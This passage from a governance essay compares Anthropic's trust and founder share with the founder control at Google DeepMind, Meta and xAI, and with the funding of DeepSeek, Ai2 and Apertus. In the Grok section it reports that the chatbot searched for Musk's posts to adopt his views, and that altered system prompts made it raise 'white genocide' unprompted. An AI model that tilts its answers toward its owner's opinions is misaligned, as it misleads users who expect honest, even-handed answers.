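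The trust's share has no expiry date, but the trust does not fully control its majority of four of the seven board seats. Zinner notes that the final prospectus adds an approval requirement for one of the four. If the board's nominating committee rejects the trust's choice for that seat, the decision goes to employees. The trustees can therefore be sure of filling only three seats on their own, the same number as the founders.

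Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. Nasdaq usually requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies". KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, explains that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's majority therefore allows a founder to help decide whether to approve one of the trust's directors.

This rule also helps explain Mowshowitz's view that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. With the employees' support, the founders could at least keep the trustees from filling a fourth seat. Anthropic's employees have a formal role that OpenAI's employees lacked in November 2023, when OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign. Many Anthropic employees also own shares, so they could lose money if a cautious board held back a product.

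### Who chooses the trustees, and who can change the trust

The trust has places for five trustees and had four when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the nominating committee. The committee's right to notice appears weaker than the earlier practice. When Richard Fontaine joined, Anthropic said that trustees chose new members in consultation with the company.

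In 2023, Anthropic expected most changes to the trust to be made by agreement between the trustees and either the board or the other stockholders. It also included "failsafe" provisions that let a supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized those provisions early on. It argued that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked, because stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it and the details were secret. The charter in force in October 2026 seemed to protect the trust better. According to loops, it had no provision for overriding the trust, and converting Class T into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. But the trust agreement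 was still unpublished, and loops presumed that it let some large majority dissolve the trust.

The founder share could strongly affect whether an amendment passes. If an amendment requires a supermajority of the general vote, the founders could block it with their 50.1%, but they would need about half of the Class A votes to reach a threshold of, say, 75%. If each class votes separately, public stockholders have more influence, and if employees must also agree, they could block a change. Stokel-Walker concludes that any change would need substantial agreement among several parties.

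### What 10% of the ordinary shares can decide

Suppose a pension fund buys 10% of Anthropic's Class A shares, which would cost roughly $90 billion at the offer price of $83. All Class A shares together carry 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund has

10% × 49.9% = 4.99%

of that vote. If every other Class A holder sides with the fund, they still lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. The prospectus warns buyers that they generally cannot affect the result of a vote or an election "regardless of how they vote".

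| Situation | The fund's effective share of the vote | Can it change the result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The founders agree among themselves | 4.99% | No |
| The founders are deadlocked | 10% | Yes, if the other Class A votes are close |
| The trust chooses its directors | None | No |
| The Class F share no longer exists | 10% | Yes, in a close vote on anything outside the trust's control |

If the founders deadlock, their share splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote, so the fund could decide the outcome. For example, if holders of 48% of the Class A shares favour a proposal and holders of 42% oppose it, the fund can defeat it by 52 to 48 by voting its 10% against. But the founders can avoid this by reaching a majority among themselves, which takes four votes while all seven remain. Three dissenting founders therefore cannot use the public's votes to win.

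The fund would also own far more than the $2 million of shares it needs to sue over the directors' balancing duty.

### A dangerous model with large expected sales

Suppose Anthropic expects a new model to earn $20 billion in its first year. Its testers then find that the model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, and that fixing the problem would take six months.

1. Management probably decides first. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on such a release.
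2. The board can overrule management and, if necessary, dismiss the chief executive. It has a safety and risk committee, which in October 2026 consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell, both of whom the trust had chosen. If all four trust seats are filled and those directors agree, they can stop the release against the wishes of the other three.
3. If the board allows the release, the trustees can remove their directors and choose new ones. For one seat they may also need the approval of the nominating committee or the employees.
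4. Outside stockholders can sue, complain or sell their shares. They cannot replace anyone on the board while the founders agree.

The trustees would probably act too late, because a company can release a model in a day, while they would have to learn of the test results, find new directors and wait for a board meeting. Morley and colleagues wrote that the charter gave the trustees advance notice of certain key actions "by the board". Under that wording, management would not have to notify the trustees of a release it approved on its own.

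Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, describes the trust as opaque but able to stop company decisions. The prospectus gives Class T no vote on general stockholder matters, so the trust probably has this power only through the directors it chooses. Those directors don't have to do what the trustees want in a particular case.

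The trust's four directors could also dismiss Dario Amodei if he wanted to hold the model back and they wanted the revenue. The founders' 50.1% would not prevent this, because the board appoints the chief executive. The structure therefore restrains a reckless founder only if the trust has chosen more cautious directors.

Directors might also approve the release for reasons other than greed. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow down unless its rivals do, and it expects to lose to them if it cannot use AI to speed up its AI research. A director who accepted this could argue that a six-month delay would let a less careful company take the market. The balancing duty permits that argument, although by the end of November Amodei had delayed a training run on his own initiative. Mowshowitz also thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices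 for safety, which would make a long delay more surprising to investors.

### A hostile bid

The two special shares give Anthropic much better protection against a takeover. Suppose a rival offers 30% more than the market price for the whole company. A merger ordinarily needs approval from the board and then the stockholders. The trust's four directors can block it at the board, and the founders can block it in the stockholder vote, each without the other's agreement. Directors may consider what the buyer would do with Claude as well as the price.

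The rival could then bypass the board and buy shares on the market. That would give it a large part of the profits but not control, because all Class A shares together carry only 49.9% of the general vote. Buying Amazon's and Google's stakes wouldn't give it control either. Their Class N shares would generally carry votes once sold, but only within the same 49.9%.

The bidder's position would improve once most of the founders had left and the Class F share had disappeared. With a majority of the Class A shares, it could then win the three seats that the trust doesn't choose. But according to KSL, the board would by then have divided into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms, so the bidder could need several annual elections to win all three. It would still face the trust's four directors.

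At that point, a bidder would have the most to gain from changing the trust or taking over its Class T share. Anthropic has planned for a takeover of the share. Even if the new holder were not bound by Anthropic's mission, directors would have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is limited because the new holder could choose directors with a very different idea of what benefits humanity. It is less clear what would replace the founders' role in amending the trust once their own share was gone, and this may depend on the unpublished trust agreement.

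None of these rules would stop a rival from hiring Anthropic's staff, as Microsoft offered to do with OpenAI's in November 2023.

### The case for insulation from investors

Anthropic's best argument for the trust is that stockholders don't bear most of the harm if a model goes badly wrong. An investor can own a small stake in each of several labs and sell within seconds, but people who own no shares cannot opt out of a pandemic or an attack on a power grid. Ordinary stockholder elections leave the choice of directors to people who benefit from a risky release and exclude most of the people it could hurt.

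Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity in the company. They own about 240 million Class A shares each, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so the pledges total about $112 billion. In an ordinary company, these gifts would reduce their votes, but the founder share also lets them give away the full 80%, keep about 2% of Anthropic between them and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% and keep a say over that vote.

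Critics of founder control worry that someone who holds most of the votes but little of the equity bears only a small part of the loss from a bad decision. This concern is still mostly theoretical at Anthropic, since a founder who kept 20% would have shares worth about $4 billion. Giving shares away also doesn't always transfer the votes. Rijo found in the prospectus exhibits that Dario Amodei votes shares belonging to two charities.

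Anthropic's public benefit fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, roughly a twentieth of the company, according to Lichtenberg. They were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, less than half of what the OpenAI Foundation held at the end of 2025 but enough to make the fund one of the largest pools of charitable money in the world. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the fund cannot use its shares to elect or dismiss directors, so it can distribute the profits from AI but gives the public no control over how Anthropic makes them. Like the founders' pledges and the OpenAI Foundation's stake, the fund is worth more when the share price rises.

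Anthropic's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report reposted by Ya Libnan. The founders know the technology well, but that alone doesn't justify a permanent majority, and the description comes from the company they control. A stronger argument for Anthropic's structure is that it divides power between the founders, who cannot choose most of the board, and the trustees, who cannot win a general vote.

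### Are the trustees independent?

That argument fails if the trustees always agree with the founders, who helped select the first group. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role could help preserve the mission or could raise questions about the trustees' independence. Both are possible because founders who care about safety would look for trustees who share their views, and those trustees may find it hardest to believe that the founders are making a mistake.

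The present trustees owe their positions less directly to the founders. Only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains from the first group. Fontaine heads a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in 2026. Their reputations don't depend on Anthropic. Trustees also own none of its equity, as Anthropic (2026) emphasised when Bernanke was appointed. Unlike Anthropic's executives and most of its staff, they would not become poorer if the company gave up $20 billion in sales.

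But independence from investors doesn't give trustees the knowledge to challenge a technical decision. The prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended areas of expertise, yet none of the four built a career in it. Paul Christiano, an original trustee who did, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This seems right, and it matters most in a case like the weapons example, where trustees would have to judge whether the testers or the managers had understood the evidence correctly. The trustees have an obvious opportunity to fill the fifth seat with someone who can make that judgment.

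### The investors' objection

Corporate lawyers and large investors complain more broadly that managers who cannot lose an election are accountable to nobody. Stockholders are often short-sighted, but they can usually replace directors who waste money, ignore a scandal or keep a failing chief executive. Most large American companies have moved to annual elections for every director this century, which makes boards more responsive to investors. Anthropic plans not to hold annual elections for every director once the founders' share is gone.

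Its public purpose makes the complaint stronger, because managers could argue that almost any decision serves "the long-term benefit of humanity." They could defend a costly delay, a rushed release or an acquisition that mainly made their company bigger, and a court would have trouble saying they were wrong. Outsiders can at least judge an ordinary company's managers by its profits.

The complaint isn't quite accurate for Anthropic, because the trust's directors can dismiss the chief executive, while Zuckerberg and Musk face no comparable body. But it applies with some force to the trustees, who choose their own successors and renew their own terms. Morley and colleagues wrote that the trust agreement can be enforced by the company and by stockholders who have owned enough of it for long enough. So the legal power to hold trustees to their purpose belongs to the company they supervise and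 to investors with a financial interest. Nobody represents the public in that arrangement, whereas state attorneys general oversee the OpenAI Foundation.

Investors who dislike the structure can refuse to buy shares or pay less for them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's public benefit status might lower the price, particularly if it drew attention again as it had during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. There was little sign of this in November, when Anthropic sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, and they closed at $88.91 on the 20th. Buyers may have approved of the structure, but the price is equally consistent with their expecting the trust never to cost them much. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put the structure under increasing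 pressure.

### An experiment that outsiders can partly observe

Frazier calls Anthropic "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we’ve seen", and discussed the prospectus in similar terms with the corporate law scholar Roberto Tallarita in *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (2026). There is a good case for treating Anthropic as an experiment. Boards that answer to stockholders were not designed for a product that might harm millions of outsiders, and OpenAI's charity board failed its first serious test. Nobody knows which alternative works, so a company that tries one may at least produce evidence.

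The experiment will be hard to interpret, though, if the trustees never remove a director. They may have chosen good directors, managers may avoid decisions the trustees would oppose, or the trustees may not want a fight. It would be a clearer test if the directors they chose imposed a costly decision that the founders opposed, or if the trustees replaced a director after a decision the founders backed.

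The listing makes some of this easier to see. A public company in the United States generally has to announce within four business days when a director leaves or joins the board, so outsiders should learn quickly if the trustees replace somebody. They may not learn why, because the trust doesn't have to make public filings of its own, as loops points out.

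## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: labs inside founder-controlled companies

The best way to judge whether Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation makes a difference is to compare those labs with ones that have no similar body. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and xAI all belong to companies whose founders hold most of the votes, and none has an outside body that protects a mission. The comparison is imperfect because their parent companies have large revenues from other businesses, so a difference in behaviour could come from the money instead of the legal form. In *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Lévesque (2026) compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Alphabet, which serves as the ordinary for-profit company, and concludes that all three settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money.

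### DeepMind's attempt at independence

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, for $400 million in 2014. Before selling, DeepMind's founders, who included Demis Hassabis, got Google to promise that it would set up an ethics board to oversee the technology and keep the technology out of military use. Google never announced who sat on the board, and the founders to whom it had made the promises became its employees after the sale.

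DeepMind nevertheless had a great deal of freedom for several years. Sifted describes a lab that could pursue basic research in robotics, safety and protein folding with its parent's money and hardware. Hassabis reportedly turned down a joint venture with OpenAI around 2019 and gave low priority to a financial trading project, even though the project had led to talks with the asset manager BlackRock. In the same period DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold in 2024.

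All this depended on Google's consent, and DeepMind's managers spent years trying to turn it into a legal right. They proposed a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The Journal's sources said the founders did not think a single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021 and left the review of DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives. The research continued much as before, and DeepMind began giving away AlphaFold's predictions that July, but the lab no longer had any prospect of gaining a legal right to refuse Google's demands.

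Google wanted a competitor to ChatGPT, so in April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the company's other main AI group. An introduction to a Verge interview, reposted by techyes, attributes the decision to ChatGPT's success and a new threat from Microsoft in search. The merged lab's main task became Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and many of its other products. The merger worked for a while. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 outperformed every rival in late 2025 and that OpenAI declared an internal emergency.

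By August 2026 Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release deadlines. Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became DeepMind's chairman, saying he wanted time for "the big picture". Google did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over daily operations and reports to Pichai. DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the lab was losing some of its independence, while a Google spokesperson said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. A late product is a normal reason for a parent company to reorganise a division, but DeepMind might have been able to refuse if it had the separate legal status its managers had wanted.

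### Google's pledge on weapons

Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. In February 2025 it removed the promise from its AI principles. No shareholder, regulator or court had to agree, because the promise was only a published policy. Hassabis and another Google executive, James Manyika, argued at the time that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help support national security.

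Fourteen months later, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, dismissed the contract's restrictions as "meaningless weasel words". Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June after months of trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls that senior managers insisted Google wouldn't give in, and that Hassabis maintained afterwards that the company's principles "haven't changed". Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, also left over military contracts.

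Alphabet could have afforded to lose this contract more easily than any independent lab, so financial need doesn't explain the decision well. Google may have wanted good relations with the government, or its executives may have believed their own argument about democracies. xAI signed a similar agreement, and so did OpenAI, despite its charitable parent. Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's refusal is hard to reconcile with Lévesque's conclusion that every lab ends up choosing money, although one refusal can't show that Anthropic's trust was responsible for it.

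### Meta's open and closed models

Mark Zuckerberg's 13% of Meta gives him 61% of the votes because most of his shares carry ten votes each. If a founder's ten-vote shares are a fraction x of all shares, and everyone else has one vote per share, then

founder's share of the votes = 10x / (10x + (1 − x)) = 10x / (1 + 9x)

For x = 13%, the formula gives 60%, close to the reported figure. A majority requires x to exceed 1/11, or about 9.1%, so Zuckerberg could sell roughly 30% of his shares and still outvote all other shareholders combined.

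From 2023, Zuckerberg used this freedom to publish the weights of Meta's Llama models, which had cost a great deal to train. He gave commercial reasons in a July 2024 letter. Meta earned its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models, so free copies cost it little revenue. Apple's rules had restricted Meta's phone apps, and he did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. He also expected Meta to benefit from outside developers' improvements to Llama.

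These reasons applied only while Meta had more to gain from wide use of its models than from keeping them exclusive. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, the first model from an expensively rebuilt research group under Alexandr Wang, as a closed model. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) calls the closed release a pivot from Meta's earlier strategy and reports that Meta's shares rose 6%. Investors may have been pleased mainly that Meta had a competitive model again.

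Meta has since returned to open releases, though not for its best model. In August it published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer and was trained partly on the outputs of the closed Muse Spark. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg warned against a few companies or governments controlling superintelligence (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Fortune (2026) suggests that Meta wanted to regain momentum, reassure investors and give users and governments a political reason to support the company.

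In September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights. The EU's AI Act may have made publishing them less attractive. The Act exempts open models from some obligations, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that the exemption does not cover frontier models.

A month later Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model for programming and for agents that carry out tasks. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) calls it the strongest American open model "by quite some margin". Excluding that model and one from the start-up Reflection, Lambert counts more than 20 Chinese open models ahead of the best Western one. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta kept the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary.

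As of late 2026, Meta gives away strong models but keeps its strongest to itself. This is sensible for a company behind the leaders, and outside developers benefit from it. But Zuckerberg's warning about concentrated power would be more convincing if he applied it to Muse Wonder, or to his own voting power at Meta. Nobody at Meta could have made him keep publishing in April, and nobody could make him cancel an open release that Meta's own safety researchers thought too dangerous. Meta cannot recall a model's weights once other people have downloaded them.

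### xAI from benefit corporation to part of SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, committed to "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to get an outside assessment of its compliance every year and to publish a report on its impact.

xAI gave up this status in May 2024, according to state records described in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. It made no announcement, and the change became news only the following year. At the time, Musk was pursuing an earlier version of his lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public mission. The loss of the status probably changed little in practice, since benefit corporations are hard to hold to their purpose even when they keep it. It did end xAI's duty to report on that purpose, and it shows how weak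 such a commitment is when the person who made it also controls the company.

Musk then combined xAI with two of his other companies. xAI acquired the social network X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX acquired xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) classifies both as transactions between companies "under common control", meaning that Musk controlled both companies in each deal. X gave the lab data and a place to distribute its chatbot, Grok, and SpaceX gave it money. The AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while the satellite internet service Starlink brought in nearly 70% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

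Musk still holds the deciding votes, though estimates of his share differ. Before SpaceX's listing in 2026, the pension funds quoted by Fortune (2026) expected him to have 79%. *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a pre-listing letter from the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, gives 85.1% before the listing, rising to 88.4%. Parekh's more recent estimate is about 84%. Any of these shares would be enough to decide a shareholder vote.

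Musk's control of SpaceX's board does not depend on his majority of the votes. Holders of the company's ten-vote Class B shares elect 51% of the directors for as long as a single Class B share exists, according to the Council of Institutional Investors. Musk owns most of Class B. Zuckerberg has to keep 9.1% of Meta to choose most of its board, but Musk would not have to keep that much of SpaceX. SpaceX's arrangement has no expiry date, whereas Anthropic's founder share disappears once too few founders remain.

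The boards of SpaceX and Tesla have each formed a special committee to explore a merger. Dow (2026) argues in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that the deal would dilute every shareholder except Musk. Parekh nevertheless expects Musk's share of the votes to fall. Both can be true because economic ownership and voting power can move in different directions.

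### How Musk's views reached Grok

SpaceX's *S-1/A#2*, an amended prospectus, presents Grok as part of a mission to develop "truth-seeking artificial intelligence". The company can change Grok's answers without retraining the model by editing its system prompt, a set of standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. An engineer can edit one sentence and alter millions of answers the same day.

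In July 2025 an X user asked Grok what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was, and Grok named misinformation. Musk publicly called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day Grok named low birth rates, a subject Musk often posts about. The New York Times, which reported this exchange that September, also put a standard set of political questions to successive versions of Grok. It found that xAI's changes had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, though answers to some others had moved to the left.

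Other episodes are less clear. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed it and blamed an employee who had acted without approval. In May Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, another of Musk's themes, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. These explanations may be true, but they would mean that xAI had weak control over instructions that reached all of Grok's users.

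Grok also searched for Musk's opinions without being instructed to. In July 2025, Simon Willison asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and found that it searched X for Musk's posts before answering. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but belonged to xAI, so it looked for the views of the company or its owner. xAI then changed the prompt.

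Musk replies to his critics that other chatbots lean to the left and that he is correcting a bias. Every lab shapes its models' answers to political questions, and some of Musk's complaints about other models may be fair. But it is unusual for one person to be able to object to an answer in public and get a different one within a day. Theories that trace a lab's decisions to its investors' need for a return don't explain this very well. A politically distinctive chatbot might attract some customers, but it could just as easily put off businesses, and Musk didn't present the change as a commercial one.

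### Can a founder replace a mission lock?

The best argument for founder control is that a founder who cares about a mission can protect it from investors without a trust or charity. Funding from a wealthy parent company strengthens this argument, because the lab doesn't have to persuade outsiders to finance each new model. A founder with a secure majority can also ignore a bad quarter, as Zuckerberg did when he spent billions on rebuilding Meta's AI group and Musk did when he took on xAI's losses. If such a founder decided to hold back a dangerous model, no shareholder could reverse the decision, and it would take effect faster than anything Anthropic's trustees could do.

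AlphaFold, which DeepMind's defenders can cite, is better evidence for long-term funding than for founders' voting control. The project took years and led to no obvious product. AT&T's shares were spread among a great many investors, and it still funded Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor. Google also mostly left DeepMind alone while the lab developed AlphaFold. Jumper, who led the project with Hassabis, moved to Anthropic in June 2026.

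Jeff Dean's departure is further evidence against the claim that founder control removes financial pressure. Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 after 27 years to start Discovery Loop with several colleagues. He said it might make decisions "not necessarily in the company's purist financial interests", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Larry Page and Sergey Brin could have used their votes to give him that freedom inside Google. Instead, Dean chose to make Discovery Loop a public benefit corporation, though Google is an investor and its cloud provider.

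The critics' main objection is that nobody inside the company can overrule the founder. Only Class B shareholders can remove Musk as SpaceX's chief executive, chairman or director, so he can lose those jobs only if he votes against himself. Fortune quotes the pension funds' description of this as true "as a mathematical matter". The Council of Institutional Investors also objected to several other rules that SpaceX proposed before its listing:

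- Shareholders would need 3% of the company to sue directors on its behalf.
- Disputes would go to a Texas business court or, failing that, to compulsory arbitration, and shareholders could not bring class actions.
- SpaceX would not need a board with a majority of independent directors.
- Musk and some other directors would have no duty to refrain from competing with SpaceX.

The last of these matters a good deal for xAI because Musk could start a competing AI project at another of his companies while still running SpaceX, and the rule would make it hard for SpaceX's shareholders to complain. By contrast, an Anthropic founder who wanted to escape the trust would have to leave the company's models behind.

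Alphabet is a partial exception, because its controlling founders no longer run the company. Page and Brin could overrule Pichai, or have the board replace him, if they thought he was neglecting safety. Brin has come out of retirement to work on Gemini, but there is no public sign that either founder has tried to restore the weapons pledge or DeepMind's independence.

DeepMind's employees are attempting something harder than OpenAI's employees did in November 2023, when staff got their way but wanted the same thing as the investors. DeepMind's employees oppose a contract that their parent company wants. Two unions applied to Britain's Central Arbitration Committee on 12 November 2026 for a ballot on their behalf, after Google had declined for months to recognise the unions voluntarily. A Google DeepMind spokesperson said the company had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who wanted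 a union and staff who didn't, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The proposed union would represent between 1,000 and 1,200 people.

Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that union organisers at Google DeepMind want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on systems that would let armies automate killing. Winning the recognition ballot would not give them that right, because British law generally requires an employer to negotiate with a union recognised this way only over pay, hours and holidays. Google could therefore recognise the union and still refuse to discuss the Pentagon contract. The employees would have more influence if enough of them were willing to strike or resign, and rival labs are eager to hire them.

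## DeepSeek, Ai2 and Apertus: labs funded in other ways

Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI depend on parent companies that expect AI to help their other businesses. By contrast, a hedge fund paid for DeepSeek, a charity pays for most of the work of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, and Swiss public universities built Apertus on a public supercomputer. If investors' need for a return decides what a lab builds, these three should have built something different from the other labs.

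### DeepSeek's turn to outside investors

Liang Wenfeng set up DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, which already owned thousands of Nvidia chips. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of V3, the model R1 is built on, cost about $5.6 million on 2,048 Nvidia chips. That figure leaves out salaries and earlier experiments, so High-Flyer spent far more to create the lab. DeepSeek released R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter or sell the model.

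DeepSeek has published its methods more freely than its data. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains how the lab trains a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, and then trains a single model to imitate all of them. Another lab with enough chips could try the same method, but it would have to find its own training text.

High-Flyer funded DeepSeek until June 2026. DeepSeek then raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), including some 20 billion from Liang, according to Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). Liang told investors that DeepSeek was interested only in making its models more intelligent. By the end of October the company had raised another 105.5 billion yuan (about $15.8 billion), which would pay for less than five months of Anthropic's compute at the third-quarter rate.

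Like the American labs, DeepSeek has taken investment from a competitor and from possible suppliers. The competitor is Tencent, which runs a cloud business and develops its own models. It invested 10 billion yuan in each round, 智东西 reports, and is now among DeepSeek's largest shareholders. The possible suppliers are the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker CXMT. But these stakes are small. Tencent's is a little under 4% at the reported valuations.

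The Chinese state has even less power as a shareholder. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the second-round partnership holds 17.3% of DeepSeek. State-backed investors supplied 27% of that round, so their share of the partnership amounts to about 4.7% of the company. Liang controls the partnership's votes.

The state has much more power as a regulator. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", whoever funds them, and DeepSeek's own chatbot avoids subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. Open weights weaken this control abroad. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on these subjects and published the new version.

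In July 2026, Beijing appeared to be moving towards limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* (Hsiao, 2026). A lab cannot publish weights for anyone to download and also keep them from foreigners, so a strict rule would end open releases of DeepSeek's best models without a shareholder vote. In October, the US government barred civilian agencies from buying or using DeepSeek's products, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper.

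### Ai2 and the limits of donations

Ai2 recently faced much the same problem as OpenAI's founders did in 2017. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it as a nonprofit in 2014, and it has about 200 staff. It publishes far more than DeepSeek does. *Olmo 3* (2025) came with its training data, code and copies of the model saved at every stage of training. Outside researchers who notice odd reasoning in the model can search the training data for its source or check when in training it appeared, which they can't do with Claude or ChatGPT.

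The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia are backing an Ai2-led project to build open models for science with $152 million over five years. Anthropic spent that much on compute every day and a half in the third quarter of 2026. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire in March that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether donations were best spent on trying to keep pace.

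Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left that month because he wanted to work at the frontier. He went to Microsoft with two leading model researchers, including Hanna Hajishirzi, a co-leader of the Olmo project. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* describes another reason for the departures. Ai2's main funder, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Allen's instructions, was replacing general annual funding with grants for particular proposals. People familiar with the change expected the foundation to favor applied work over open language models. The foundation said it was still developing its strategy.

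Unlike OpenAI, Ai2 remained a charity, and it lost some of its best researchers to one of the companies it offered an alternative to. It also has to please its funders. Google is giving it about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to turn a Google weather model into an open climate tool, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026). The NSF presented its grant to Ai2 as a way to produce open models that "enhance America's global AI dominance". Ai2 has nevertheless kept publishing, and on 30 November 2026 it announced another series of open releases, including tools for training models.

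### Apertus, a model built by public universities

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe several choices that a company would have had less reason to make:

- About 40% of the training text is in languages other than English. It covers 1,811 languages, although the developers trained the model to hold conversations in only 149.
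- They left out websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their text. They applied these refusals, as of January 2025, to older copies of the web as well.
- During training they skipped some words when measuring the model's errors, so that it would not learn passages by heart. It did not recite texts word for word even after it had seen them 128 times.

Apertus publishes its weights, code, intermediate versions and scripts for rebuilding the training data. An outside review, AI Accountability Lab's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), rates the public summary of that data highly for completeness but gives it only 48 out of 100 for the clarity of its general information.

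These choices have attracted users with unusual needs. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the canton of Ticino is adopting Apertus to translate official documents. The canton's migration office handles personal papers in many languages and needs strong data protection. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages because it wanted to know exactly what the model had learned from. But Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, had not used Apertus for any client and found that it was still worse than commercial models at keeping its answers to the sources it was given.

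An engineer at a Swiss company that uses Apertus estimated that at launch the model was about two years behind the best American ones. Imanol Schlag, a project leader, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that it was never meant to compete with them.

### Was it a shortage of computing power?

A common estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters that work on each token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and trained on 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion.

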